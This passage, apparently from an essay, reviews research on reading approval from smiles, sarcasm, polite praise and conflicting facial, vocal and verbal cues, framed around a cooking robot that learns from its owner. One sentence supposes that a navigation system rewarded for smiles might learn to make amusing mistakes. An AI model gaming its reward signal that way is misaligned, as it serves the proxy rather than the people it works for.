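Some researchers still defend the older view. In 2021 Sheldon and colleagues argued that Duchenne smiles reliably signal both the presence and the strength of positive emotion. In reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* reviews the studies they cited and finds none that fully supports the idea that these smiles indicate only felt pleasure. That is a high standard, since imperfect evidence can still be useful. But a flat smile like the owner's, which barely moves the mouth, probably wouldn't move the muscles around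 the eyes whether or not the owner liked the stew.

### Smiling at a broken form

People may not bother to be polite to a machine, in which case a smile at a robot would be a more reliable sign of approval than a smile at a host. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, came close to testing this by giving 27 graduate students at MIT a web form designed to frustrate them.

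The form had a large timer in the middle of the screen and a false message that 94.5% of people finished in under two minutes. It rejected the date because of its format, then rejected a personal description for being shorter than 500 characters. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so students could not carry their text over to the next attempt. The form then showed a series of distorted, nearly illegible words to type and marked every answer wrong. The final instruction was to look into the camera and explain why they, unlike most people, had failed to finish in time. Two students were so annoyed that they later refused to tell the camera a funny story.

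Close to 90% of the students smiled while frustrated. In an earlier, separate experiment, the researchers asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience and encouraged them to show their frustration. About 90% of them did not smile. People evidently don't associate smiling with frustration, even though they do it when they are frustrated. Software trained on acted frustration would also fail to make that association. Real reactions were also much harder to classify. Five standard methods averaged 82% accuracy when sorting the acted clips into frustration, delight and neutral, but only 42% on the real ones, where always guessing "neutral" would have scored 38%.

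The students were alone in the room, so this result seems to count against Ekman and Friesen. But the students were talking to a camera, and some of them opened their complaint with a big smile, as people do when they greet someone, and then hardly smiled again. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students may have been addressing an imaginary listener. They cite a 1991 experiment in which Fridlund found that people who believed their friends were watching the same pleasant film in another room smiled as much as people who sat with their friends. They also consider whether the students smiled out of politeness towards colleagues at MIT, or because smiling helps people to cope. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

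The researchers then compared 20 frustrated smiles, recorded while students filled in the form, with 14 delighted smiles, recorded later while students watched a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably. The frustrated smiles lasted 7.5 seconds on average and the delighted ones 13.8. Delighted smiles were also stronger, averaging 76 against 47 on a software scale that runs to 100, and in some students they built up gradually to a peak.

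Ten people watched the 34 clips without sound. They recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones, and nine of the ten mistook one frustrated smile for a delighted one. A program that tracked the strength of each smile second by second got 92% right overall and identified every frustrated smile.

The 92% figure calls for caution because it comes from only 34 clips. The researchers tested the program on one clip at a time, so it may have trained on other clips of the same student. The two sets of smiles also came from different activities. A video of a laughing baby gives people a reason to keep smiling, while a form keeps them busy, so the program may partly have learned to tell watching from typing. The result doesn't show that timing can separate a polite smile from a pleased one in the same situation.

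### Drivers and their navigation systems

A later study by Abdić, Fridman and colleagues, *Driver Frustration Detection from Audio and Video in the Wild*, used recordings of people entering addresses into a car's voice navigation system while driving on real roads. Afterwards the drivers rated their frustration with the system from 1 to 10. The researchers chose 20 drivers whose faces were clearly visible and whose ratings were either low (1 to 3) or high (7 to 9).

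In *Detecting Driver Frustration from Audio and Video in the Wild*, by Abdić, Fridman and colleagues, satisfied drivers' faces barely moved, while frustrated drivers' faces moved a lot and often smiled. On a companion page, visitors can guess which of two drivers is frustrated. Most emotion-reading software would probably pick the driver who rated their frustration at 1 rather than the one who rated it at 9.

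A program used a single clip of a driver's face to distinguish frustrated drivers from satisfied ones with 81% accuracy, and it worked on drivers it had not seen in training. Smile strength was one of the five most useful kinds of measurement, alongside the position and tilt of the head. Abdić and colleagues think a smile may be among the strongest signs of frustration in a car. They warn that an observer would be tempted to label a smiling driver as content, and note that an earlier study of drivers' speech classed good humour as a non-negative emotion. Raters whom companies pay to judge how a user feels could make the same mistake.

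The drivers may well have been amused. Abdić and colleagues suggest that people found it funny when the system misunderstood them, and each driver's single rating covered dozens of clips, so it could miss moments of amusement. A driver could then have smiled with real amusement at an error they disapproved of, like the people who smiled when the simulated taxi hit parked cars. A navigation system rewarded for every smile might learn to make mistakes with addresses that amuse drivers.

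### People who smile differently

Hoque and colleagues found that some students smiled much more weakly when frustrated than when delighted, while one smiled in much the same way both times. The clear differences they saw in a few students disappeared when they averaged across the group. A robot could therefore learn something useful about one owner's smiles and be wrong about the next owner's.

People also differ in how much their faces move, and these differences are fairly stable across situations. Suppose two people share the robot and the stew, and one grins at everything while the other rarely does. A robot that adds up smiles will learn to cook to the taste of the one who grins. To treat them equally, it would have to compare each person's expression with their usual one.

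Illness and medical treatment can also change facial expressions. Parkinson's disease and facial paralysis reduce facial movement, so a person can enjoy a meal without showing it. Botulinum toxin injected to smooth crow's feet weakens the muscle around the eye, so a program that counts only Duchenne smiles as signs of enjoyment might miss a treated person's enjoyment.

Culture affects how people read faces as well as how they make them. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* cites a comparison in which people in Japan relied more on the eyes to judge emotion and people in the United States more on the mouth. Crivelli and Fridlund describe research in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. Islanders there linked smiling faces with laughing, feeling good, or a local idea of magical attraction, while Western participants linked them with happiness. The islanders also saw a gasping face as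 a threat, whereas Ekman's account treats it as fear. Most of the smiles described so far came from Americans, and Girard and colleagues' volunteers all lived in the United States. A robot trained on their faces might misread people elsewhere.

Autistic people can misread other people's smiles, and their own expressions can be misread. Hoque and colleagues note that therapists teach some autistic people to look for raised lip corners and cheeks as signs of delight. Someone who followed that rule could congratulate a boss who was smiling but furious, and a robot with the same rule would make the same error. Some autistic people also use fewer or different facial expressions than others expect. A model trained mainly on non-autistic faces may take an autistic owner's ordinary expression for dislike, and the owner would have to put on smiles to get the dinners they wanted.

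### Alone, in company, or facing the robot

A smile has the fewest other explanations when the owner eats alone and is not thinking about the robot, because there is no guest to charm. In the 1990 study, the smiles of people watching alone corresponded to how much they enjoyed the films. But people rarely smile when alone, so a missing smile is weak evidence of displeasure. Nearly all the bowlers kept a straight face after a strike until they turned round, which did not mean they were disappointed.

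People smile more in company, but many of those smiles are responses to the other people. The owner may smile through a bad dinner because a friend is telling a good story. Such smiles probably still contain some information about events, since the hockey fans smiled more when their team did well. A robot would have to compare the owner's smiles with how much they usually smile at the same friends, and even that comparison would not show whether a particular smile was a response to the food or the story.

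The robot is most likely to rely on a smile directed at it after it has put the plate down and is waiting for a verdict, but this smile is also the weakest evidence of approval. Almost all of Hoque and colleagues' students smiled at some point, whether they were frustrated or delighted. If 90% of displeased owners and 95% of pleased ones smile at the robot, a smile should raise its confidence that the owner is pleased from 50% to just 51%. Looking closely at the kind of smile would help somewhat. The ten viewers judged 84% of the delighted smiles and 46% of the frustrated ones to be delighted, so a robot as accurate as they were, starting from even odds, could be about 65% confident that an owner whose smile looked delighted was pleased. For the drivers, a smile at the machine may even have been a sign of displeasure.

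Cui and colleagues got unposed reactions partly by not telling participants that the taxi might learn from their faces. A company that sells a robot cannot honestly hide this from the owner. Fridlund's film viewers smiled more when they merely believed they had an audience, so an owner who knows that the robot learns from their expression may smile more too, even when eating alone.

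## Sarcasm and polite praise

A smile at the robot is weak evidence that the owner approves, and the owner's words can mislead too, because people often say something other than what they think. Sarcastic speakers want the listener to notice the mismatch, as Rothermich and Pell pointed out, while polite speakers hope the listener won't.

### Saying the opposite

The philosopher Paul Grice explained irony as openly breaking the rule that speakers should be truthful. When the owner praises a stew that the listener can see is burnt, the listener realises that the praise can't be sincere and concludes that the owner means the opposite. Kao and Goodman (2015) point out in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* that this doesn't explain why anyone would choose to say the opposite of the truth.

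Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson suggested that an ironic speaker echoes something, such as an earlier remark that turned out to be false. "It's lovely" might echo the robot's announcement that dinner would be delicious, or the ordinary hope that it would be edible. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig thought of irony as pretence, in which the owner plays someone who would enjoy burnt stew.

None of these theories lets a robot calculate the probability that a remark is ironic. Kao and Goodman calculate it with a rational speech act model, in which a listener interprets words by asking why a speaker would have chosen them, and the speaker chooses words by predicting what a listener will conclude. The model avoids an endless loop by starting with an imaginary listener who takes every word literally.

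In Kao and Goodman's model, a speaker talking about the weather may want to convey what it is like, whether they feel good or bad about it, or how strongly they feel. Suppose Ann looks out at glorious sunshine and says "the weather is terrible". Her words misrepresent both the weather and whether she is pleased, but they do convey that she feels strongly. A listener who can see the sunshine will conclude that the strong feeling is delight. When Kao and Goodman removed strength of feeling from the model, it took "terrible" literally even on a beautiful day. Exaggeration therefore makes irony easier to recognise. Even the full model took "ok" literally, because a mild word does not suggest a strong feeling.

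They tested the model on 59 people, who saw nine photographs of weather and read a remark about each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the irony of "the weather is terrible" at 0.90 with one of the sunny photographs and 0.15 with one of the bad-weather ones. The full model's estimates of whether the speaker felt good or bad had a correlation of 0.96 with people's estimates. The correlation was 0.45 for a version that used only the literal meaning of the words and 0.84 for one that used only the photograph.

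Context probably matters less in ordinary conversation than it did in the experiment. The experiment paired words with photographs at random, so the two contradicted each other far more often than they do in everyday talk. Participants also had to say how ironic each remark was before saying what the speaker thought, which may have made them think of irony.

Still, a robot with strong evidence that it has burnt the stew should give little weight to praise. Suppose its sensors make it 95% sure that dinner is ruined, and the owner says "it's lovely" after 60% of good dinners and, sarcastically, after 20% of ruined ones. The remark should then raise the robot's estimate that the dinner is good only from 5% to 14%, and the robot mostly learns that the owner minds enough to be sarcastic.

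Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) object that models like this one have to specify people's motives for speaking figuratively, such as expressing annoyance. Their alternative leaves out motives and estimates whether the speaker is being literal or ironic. That may be enough to tell whether the owner liked the stew, but it would not show how much they minded.

### Is there a sarcastic voice?

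A robot that does not know the stew is burnt would have to detect the sarcasm in the owner's voice or face. Patricia Rockwell's *Lower, Slower, Louder* (2000) tested whether listeners could recognize sarcasm from the voice alone, using recordings filtered to obscure the words. Sarcasm that speakers had produced on request tended to be lower, slower and louder, and listeners could distinguish it from sincere speech, but they could not do so with spontaneous sarcasm.

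Other researchers doubt that sarcasm has a distinctive tone. The overview *Irony* reports that Salvatore Attardo and his colleagues, and Gregory Bryant and Jean Fox Tree, argue that speakers mark irony only by contrast, for instance with the context. On this view, a blank face can signal sarcasm in someone who is usually animated but mean nothing in someone who is always deadpan.

People also tend to slow down when they want to sound polite, according to *New psychology research finds a subtle link between speaking speed and politeness* (Dolan, 2026). A drawn-out "it's lovely" could therefore come from an owner who is mocking the robot or one who is trying to be nice to it.

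*Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUStARD, which was for years the standard test of whether software could combine such cues. It contains 690 clips, mostly from television comedies, each with the dialogue that came before it. Half the clips are sarcastic. Using several channels together reduced the error rate by up to 12.9% compared with using one. But comedy actors perform sarcasm so that an audience will notice it, which makes the clips more like Rockwell's posed recordings than her spontaneous ones. A high score on MUStARD also wouldn't show that a system can recognise polite praise, which speakers try to make sound sincere.

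### What a polite speaker wants

Sarcasm usually depends on knowledge that speaker and listener share, whereas polite praise works best when the listener doesn't know the truth. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, studied a case of this kind. Bob has recited a poem, has no idea how good it was, and asks Ann. She may want to inform him, to make him feel good, and to appear to be a certain kind of person. The model gives each possible remark w a score, or utility, that depends on her true verdict s:

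U = ω_inf · ln P(s | w) + ω_soc · E[V | w] + ω_pres · ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

P(s | w) is the probability Bob assigns to Ann's true verdict after hearing the remark, so the first term is higher for informative remarks. E[V | w] is how good he will think his poem was, on average, so the second term is higher for flattering remarks, true or not. The number φ is the balance between honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only honest), and the third term is higher for remarks that give that impression. C(w) is the effort of using more words. The three ω's are weights. As in Jeon and colleagues' model of choice, the probability of each remark is proportional to exp(α·U), where α is the speaker's reliability.

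In the next example, the owner dislikes the stew. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the owner either likes a dinner (worth 3 to the cook) or dislikes it (worth 0), and chooses from three remarks. A literal listener would put the chance that the owner liked it at 95% after "it's lovely", 60% after "it's not bad" and 5% after "I don't like it". For now, we leave out the effort of speaking and the wish to make an impression, and we set α to 1. The table compares a blunt owner, who gives informing a weight of 0.9 and kindness 0.1, with a tactful owner, who gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

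| Remark about a disliked stew | Informing | Kindness | Chance a blunt owner says it | Chance a tactful owner says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't like it" | −0.05 | 0.15 | 61% | 16% |
| "It's not bad" | −0.92 | 1.80 | 33% | 40% |
| "It's lovely" | −3.00 | 2.85 | 6% | 44% |

For the tactful owner, "it's lovely" scores 0.3 × (−3.00) + 0.7 × 2.85 = 1.10, compared with 0.09 for "I don't like it". If the owners like the stew, the same calculation gives a 61% chance that the blunt owner says "it's lovely" and a 68% chance that the tactful one does. A robot that starts with even odds that the owner liked the stew and then hears "it's lovely" should raise that probability to 91% for a blunt owner, but only to 60% for a tactful one.

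The wish to make an impression adds to this. If the robot also starts at even odds on which type of owner it has, it should be 63% sure that the owner is tactful after "it's lovely" and 24% sure after "I don't like it". An owner who wants to seem kind therefore has another reason to praise the stew, while one who wants to seem honest has a reason to criticise it and may sound harsher than they feel. According to Yoon and colleagues, someone who wants to seem both honest and kind is drawn to indirect remarks such as "it's not bad".

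To test this, they asked 202 Americans what Ann would say about work that deserved between zero and three hearts, if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both, people tended to choose remarks such as "it wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. A version without kindness explained 96%, but a comparison that also penalised flexible models favoured the full version by a factor of at least 50,000.

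The wish to make an impression got the largest weight in all three conditions, even when the instructions asked only for accurate and informative feedback. This suggests that asking an owner to be honest won't stop them from thinking about how they come across. The weights are hard to compare, though, because one multiplies a count of hearts and the others multiply logarithms of probabilities. People also chose from only eight remarks, and they chose on behalf of an imaginary Ann who would not have to hear the poem again.

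The owner will have to eat the robot's cooking again, so polite praise for the lentils may get them lentils all week. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a speaker who thinks about the future may find it kind to be informative. An owner who understands that the robot learns from praise therefore has a reason to be more honest with it than with a dinner host, although they may not think of this while eating.

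### Working backwards from the words

The earlier experiments in *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) show that listeners do make this kind of correction. Thirty-five participants read whether Bob wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and then read what he said about something Ann had made, such as a cake. When Bob was trying to be nice, they assumed he liked it less than his words suggested, and they corrected more for "amazing" than for "okay". They took "bad" to mean much the same whether he was trying to be nice or honest, so criticism from someone who is trying to be nice is strong evidence of disapproval.

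When Bob was mean and called the cake "amazing", participants concluded that it was below average, presumably because they took him to be sarcastic. The model could not reproduce this, since its speakers are never ironic. A robot would need to consider politeness and irony together, because "it's lovely" could be polite or ironic.

All these participants knew what Bob wanted. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains that the model can infer the true state from the words and the speaker's goals, or the goals from the words and the true state. The robot usually knows only the words. If the owner praises every dinner, they may be easy to please or very polite, and the robot can't tell which from the words alone. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the true state. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*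 (2025), for example, fits the 2020 model to chatbots' replies in a polite-speech task. A robot could do something similar on the rare occasions when it knows the true state, such as a night when it forgot the salt and the owner hadn't asked for a dinner without it.

Culture affects people's words as well as their smiles. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) uses a model that allows for cultural differences in how much speakers care about kindness and brevity. Two owners could mean different things by "it's not bad" because they understand the words differently, or because one of them would never criticise a cook.

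### Praise for whoever is asking

People are also kinder about a product when its maker is asking. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this with 450 university students and auto rickshaw drivers in Bangalore, all men. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 of them the same music video on two identical phones, said that one phone used "my new player", and asked for their honest opinion. Of the 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

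The bias was weakest when a local interviewer spoke to students, who preferred her phone by 24 to 14. It was strongest when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, and they preferred hers by 35 to 7. The researchers then made one video visibly worse, with fewer pixels and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse video and 38 the better one. When the foreign interviewer said the worse one was hers, 27 preferred it and 19 preferred the better one.

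Some of the men in Bangalore may have sincerely thought that the interviewer's player looked better, because the script called it "new". Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) found in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* that this word can be enough to change people's preferences. Their 48 participants compared pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that worked identically but had different labels and cosmetic features. Up to 77% preferred the version labelled "new".

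But both interviewers called their player new, so novelty does not easily explain why the drivers favoured the foreign interviewer's player so much more. Dell and colleagues attribute the difference to her higher social status. The translator's presence and the two women's personalities may also have mattered. A company that sends a representative to ask customers how they like its robot should still expect inflated praise, particularly from people with less status than the representative.

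### Manners towards a machine

When the robot asks about its own cooking, it is both the maker and the interviewer. People give more positive and less varied answers when an interviewer asks about himself or herself than when a third party asks the same question. *Are people polite to computers?* (Clifford Nass and colleagues, 1999) starts from this observation and argues that people extend the same courtesy to computers.

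In the original 1994 experiment, a desktop computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated it on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, but each group had only about ten people.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. She suggests that people treat a technology as a social being only while it is new. She also suggests that modern participants may have assumed the two computers were connected, and so were polite to both. That would explain the lack of a difference only if politeness inflated the ratings equally on both machines.

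Experiments with smartphones, virtual characters and humanoid robots have mostly found small effects or none. In *One size fits all?*, people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give more social cues. Heyselaar's computer had no voice or face and never called itself "I", so her result can't show how people treat a robot that talks and asks whether they enjoyed their dinner.

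On this evidence, a designer should not assume that owners will be as polite to the robot as to a human cook. But an owner who feels no need to spare the robot's feelings may still want to spare their partner's, or to seem easygoing in front of guests.

A star rating would remove the tone of voice but not the reason for being kind. People in the computer experiments were polite even though they gave numerical ratings, and so were the men in Bangalore, who only had to pick a phone. Interpreting explicit feedback therefore requires a model of the speaker, just as interpreting a smile does. That model includes who asked, who is listening and what the person stands to gain from the answer.

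Mistakes in that model can also spread to any face-reading software trained on explicit feedback. If an owner politely gives five stars to dinners they dislike, with the same flat smile each time, the software will learn to read that smile as approval. The robot will then detect no contradiction between the face and the words.

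## Which channel people and AI models believe when the two disagree

Suppose ten people watch a recording of the owner saying "it's lovely" with a flat smile, and eight of them conclude that the owner disliked the stew. The face swayed those eight more than the words did, but whether they are right depends on what the owner actually thought of the stew. *Video Primacy* (Noller, 1985), a review of research on how people weigh words, voices and faces, distinguishes sway, meaning which channel judges rely on, from accuracy, meaning which channel helps them reach the right answer. Studies of accuracy therefore need some way of knowing what the right answer is.

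Developers who train software on human judgements need to know which channel both people and AI models believe. If the human judges trust faces too much, software that learns to copy them will too.

### The 93% claim

Dori-Hacohen (2024), in *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal*, calls the popular claim that 93% of communication is nonverbal a zombie statistic, but experts still repeat it. If the claim were true, the robot could mostly ignore what its owner says.

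The number comes from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1967, each with a different colleague. A university handout, *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?*, describes both.

Mehrabian and Morton Wiener compared words with tone of voice. They chose three pleasant words ("honey", "thanks" and "dear"), three neutral ones ("maybe", "really" and "oh") and three unpleasant ones ("don't", "brute" and "terrible"). Two speakers recorded each word in a friendly, a neutral and an unfriendly tone, so in most recordings the word and tone did not match. Participants then rated the speaker's attitude towards an imaginary listener. Those told to consider only the words relied mostly on the words. Those told to consider only the tone relied mostly on the tone, though the words still had some influence. The remaining third, who could use both, relied mainly on the tone.

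Mehrabian and Susan Ferris compared tone of voice with facial expression. Two speakers recorded only the word "maybe" in positive, neutral and negative tones, and the researchers paired each recording with photographs of faces showing positive, neutral and negative expressions. The photographs affected people's ratings more than the tone did.

Mehrabian combined the two sets of results into one formula:

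Total liking = 0.07 × liking in the words + 0.38 × liking in the voice + 0.55 × liking in the face

The 93% is the sum of the last two weights. For the stew, suppose each channel gets a score from −3 (strong dislike) to +3 (strong liking). The owner's words score +3, their voice 0 and their rather flat face −1. The total is 0.21 + 0 − 0.55 = −0.34, so the robot should conclude that the owner mildly disliked the stew. It should conclude the same if the owner says "I love this, please make it every week", because words can add at most 0.21.

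That result is absurd, and it follows from how Mehrabian got the weights. A weight of this kind measures how far people's ratings moved across the particular words, voices and faces that the experimenters chose. With "maybe" as the only word, the words could not move the ratings at all, however much attention people paid to them. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, points out that neither experiment compared all three channels at once. He also notes that the experiment with the photographs had only 37 participants, all of them female psychology students. (The textbook chapter *Nonverbal Communication* puts the number at 17.)

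In *Silent Messages*, Mehrabian restricts the formula to people talking about their feelings or attitudes. He told Lapakko that it would be absurd to apply it to a sentence about which desk drawer contains an eraser. Few people who quote the formula mention this limit. Lapakko examined 79 web pages that repeated the numbers and found only one that correctly described them as being about emotional meaning.

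This restriction does not exclude the dinner robot, though, because "it's lovely" is a statement about liking. The better objection in the robot's case is that Mehrabian measured only how much each channel influenced participants' judgments. Those judgments could not be right or wrong, because his speakers were performing a tone for a recording, to an imaginary listener, and had no real attitude to detect.

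### When the face wins

Later researchers used the term "video primacy" for people's tendency to rely more on what they see than on what they hear. Bella DePaulo and her colleagues designed a test of it in 1978, which Blanck, Rosenthal and colleagues later gave to children in *Longitudinal and Cross-Sectional Age Effects in Nonverbal Decoding Skill and Style* (1982). A woman acted out eight scenes, such as thanking someone, talking to a lost child and criticising someone for being late. The test's designers made her speech unintelligible by filtering out the high frequencies or by cutting up the tape and splicing it in random order. They made 128 items by pairing two-second clips of her face or body with the garbled voice from the same scene or a different one. The picture and the voice expressed the same kind of attitude in a quarter of the items, exactly opposite attitudes in another quarter,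 and attitudes that differed in one respect in the rest.

For clips that show a face, the video primacy score is the average rating of clips with a happy face and an unhappy voice minus the average rating of clips with an unhappy face and a happy voice. Someone whose averages are 6 and 4.5 out of 9 scores 1.5, which means that the face swayed them more. A score of zero would mean that the two had equal influence. Adults in DePaulo's experiment relied more on the picture, especially when it showed a face.

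But DePaulo had removed the words, and Mehrabian and Ferris had reduced them to "maybe". Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues (1982), in *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception*, suspected that this was why the face had counted for more. They found some support in work by Daphne Bugental and her colleagues, who had filmed actors combining friendly and unfriendly words, voices and faces. The face outweighed the words alone and the tone alone, but words and tone together outweighed the face when they agreed with each other. People rated a smiling speaker with unfriendly words and an unfriendly voice less positively than a scowling speaker with friendly words and a friendly voice.

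How other people would read the scene therefore depends heavily on the owner's tone. If "it's lovely" sounds warm, they will probably believe the words and voice over the flat smile and conclude that the owner liked the stew, but if it sounds flat, they are more likely to believe the face.

Which channel people rely on also depends on what they want to know. Howard Friedman (1978) paired four facial expressions with four sentences from a teacher to a student, then asked people how friendly the teacher was being and what grade the student was likely to get. They relied most on the face to judge friendliness and most on the words to predict the grade. Likewise, someone judging whether the owner was being pleasant will look at the owner's face, while someone guessing how many stars the owner would give the stew will pay more attention to what the owner said. A developer who asks raters "how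 does this person feel?" and treats the answer as a score for the cooking is using an answer to the friendliness question as if it answered the grade question.

Other results in Noller's review fit this pattern. People tend to rely on the face to judge whether a feeling is pleasant, and on the voice to judge how intense it is or how dominant the speaker is being. But when viewers rated the candidates in a televised US vice-presidential debate, even their judgements of how nice the men seemed depended mainly on the words. The candidates knew that millions would see them, and presumably controlled their faces.

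### Large contradictions, bad news and different judges

In DePaulo's experiment, people relied relatively less on the picture as the contradiction grew. One explanation is that a large contradiction makes people suspect that the speaker is pretending, and that they think a face is easier to control than a voice. Noller describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that the woman in DePaulo's clips never lied and others that she often did. The more lying participants expected, the less they relied on her face, but even the most suspicious group relied more on her face than on her voice.

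Paul Ekman and his colleagues ran a related experiment. Some speakers described a pleasant film honestly, while others watched an unpleasant film and had to hide their reaction, much as a polite owner might. Viewers rated both groups on 14 scales, such as how relaxed, likeable or sincere they seemed. When speakers were hiding their reaction, their voice and words influenced viewers most on 12 of the 14 scales, although nobody had told the viewers that anyone was pretending.

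Negative signals also tend to outweigh positive ones. In a 1979 study by Friedman, an angry face led to very negative ratings even with a positive sentence, and any negative face or sentence lowered the overall rating. Bugental found a more complicated pattern when people had only words and tone to judge from. The negative channel dominated if the words expressed a strong opinion, but the positive channel dominated if the opinion was mild. By that pattern, people would take "it's lovely" in a sour voice as a complaint, but would interpret "it's all right" in the same voice more favorably.

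Which channel people believe also depends on their age. In Bugental's experiments, adults took a critical remark made with a smile as roughly neutral, whereas children took it as negative. Children discounted women's smiles in particular, unless the words or voice were also friendly. Lightfoot and Bullock, in *Interpreting Contradictory Communications*, showed preschoolers, older children and adults videos of an actor whose words and face disagreed. The younger children were more likely to take either the words or the face literally. A story that gave a reason for the contradiction also changed how people understood it.

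As children grow up, they seem to become more selective about when they rely on faces. Blanck and colleagues tested 79 children aged 9 to 15 at a summer camp, and again the following year. Compared with the younger children, the older ones relied less on the picture when the contradiction was extreme than when it was slight. All the children relied less on the picture in the second year, perhaps partly because they had taken the test before.

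Among adults, women tend to rely on the face more than men do. Noller also found that when a speaker's face and voice disagreed, people were more likely to give a positive reading if the speaker was a man. Software that learned from such readings could give a man and a woman different scores for the same mixture of a smile and a flat voice, even if both approved equally.

She concluded that the research was too complicated to support any general claim about which channel matters most. That is a reasonable conclusion about which channel influences judges more, since the answer changed with the question, the speaker and the judge. It doesn't settle whether judges are right to rely on different channels in these different cases.

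### Which channel makes people right

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what the speaker really felt. Zuckerman and colleagues relied on the speakers' own reports. They asked 60 students to pick four people each: one they liked, one they disliked, one they tended to dominate and one they usually gave way to. Each student described each person three times, once honestly, once without revealing their feelings and once pretending to feel the opposite. The researchers recorded 35 seconds of each description.

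Nine judges rated how much the student really liked the person described, on a scale from 1 to 9. They saw or heard each description in five forms, including some in which a filter made the words unintelligible but kept most of the voice's expressive qualities. The table gives the average rating for liked people minus the average rating for disliked people, so a judge who could not tell the two groups apart would score zero.

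| What the judges had | Difference between liked and disliked people |
|---|---|
| Face only | 0.25 |
| Tone of voice only | 0.31 |
| Face and tone | 0.74 |
| Words and tone | 0.84 |
| Words, tone and face | 0.85 |

Adding the face to the tone more than doubled the difference, from 0.31 to 0.74. When the judges already had the words, adding the face increased it by only 0.01, so on average the face was then almost redundant for judging who liked whom. All the differences are small for a nine-point scale, partly because two thirds of the descriptions came from students who were hiding or faking their feelings.

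The same ratings can also be used to compare how much the face and the tone swayed judges. When judges saw the face and heard the filtered voice, their ratings correlated 0.24 with ratings of the face alone and 0.18 with ratings of the tone alone. When they could also understand the words, the correlations were 0.18 for the face and 0.25 for the tone. These correlations are weak, and they cover judgements of dominance and honesty as well as liking. Still, they support the suspicion that earlier experiments found video primacy because they left out the words. Perhaps people listen more closely to a voice when they can understand it.

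The robot may still need to see its owner's face. An owner who says "it's lovely" reveals much less than a student who talks for 35 seconds about a disliked classmate and chooses which anecdotes to tell, especially if the owner says it after almost every dinner. Noller found that people rely on words more when the words contain more information. A stock phrase may resemble the filtered speech more than the full speech, so the face could add a lot. The experiment did not test short polite remarks, so this is a guess.

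Noller's work with married couples shows that people can rely on the wrong channel. She asked husbands and wives to say ambiguous sentences to each other with a positive, neutral or negative meaning, and the listener had to work out which was intended. The wording was the same each time, so only the voice and face could help. Husbands generally relied more on their wives' voices, and they were more accurate when they did. Husbands in unhappy marriages relied more on what they could see, the channel they read least accurately.

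This is one of the clearest reasons to measure sway and accuracy separately. The unhappy husbands judged what their wives meant by looking at their faces, but the face was closer to being the worst evidence than the best. A developer who watched these husbands might have inferred that it was the best, because they relied on it.

### Pictures and sound in AI models

*Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CA-MER, a set of 1,500 film and television clips for testing AI models that process video, sound and text together. In 500 clips, the picture and the sound express the same emotion. In another 500, only the picture matches the emotion the researchers count as true, and in the last 500, only the sound does. In one clip, a man whose wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him speaks calmly, but his face is sad,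 and the correct answer is sadness.

Of the existing models the researchers tested, Emotion-LLaMA did best. It scored about 62 out of 100 when picture and sound agreed, 56 when only the sound was right and 50 when only the picture was right. It was therefore less accurate when the two disagreed, especially when the face was right.

Han and colleagues traced part of this bias to the way Emotion-LLaMA represents its input. Models of this kind convert everything into tokens, chunks of numbers that they process roughly as a chatbot processes pieces of words. Emotion-LLaMA uses 256 tokens for the picture and just one for the sound. In clips where the model had wrongly ignored the picture, its middle layers gave the sound token a weight above 0.15, while no picture token got much more than 0.001. The researchers suggest that the model favours sound because the information in the picture is spread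 over many tokens, most of which are of little use.

To test this, they trained new versions of the model with more and more copies of the sound token, which added no new information about anyone's feelings. As the number of copies rose, the model got better at clips where the picture was right and worse at clips where the sound was right. With 256 tokens each for sound and picture, the bias reversed, and the model did better on clips where the picture was right. Its accuracy on clips without a contradiction hardly changed.

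A developer who tested the model only on consistent clips would therefore have missed the reversal. The channel the model used depended on a formatting choice, not on whether people's faces or voices are more reliable. A software update could make a robot switch from relying on its owner's smile to relying on their tone, even though the owner had not changed.

One existing method, which simply increases a model's attention to the picture, raised Emotion-LLaMA's score by about 2.5 points on clips where the picture was right but lowered it by about 1.8 where the sound was right. Han and colleagues had more success with a method that changes only the parts of the model that favour sound unusually strongly. It raised the first score by 2.7 points and the second by 0.4. When they combined it with a new training method, the scores rose to about 56 and 60, which narrowed the gap between them but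 did not close it.

A clip's soundtrack contains both words and tone of voice. CA-MER compares the whole soundtrack with the picture, so it can't show whether a model would believe a flat voice over the words "it's lovely".

### Words and tone in audio models

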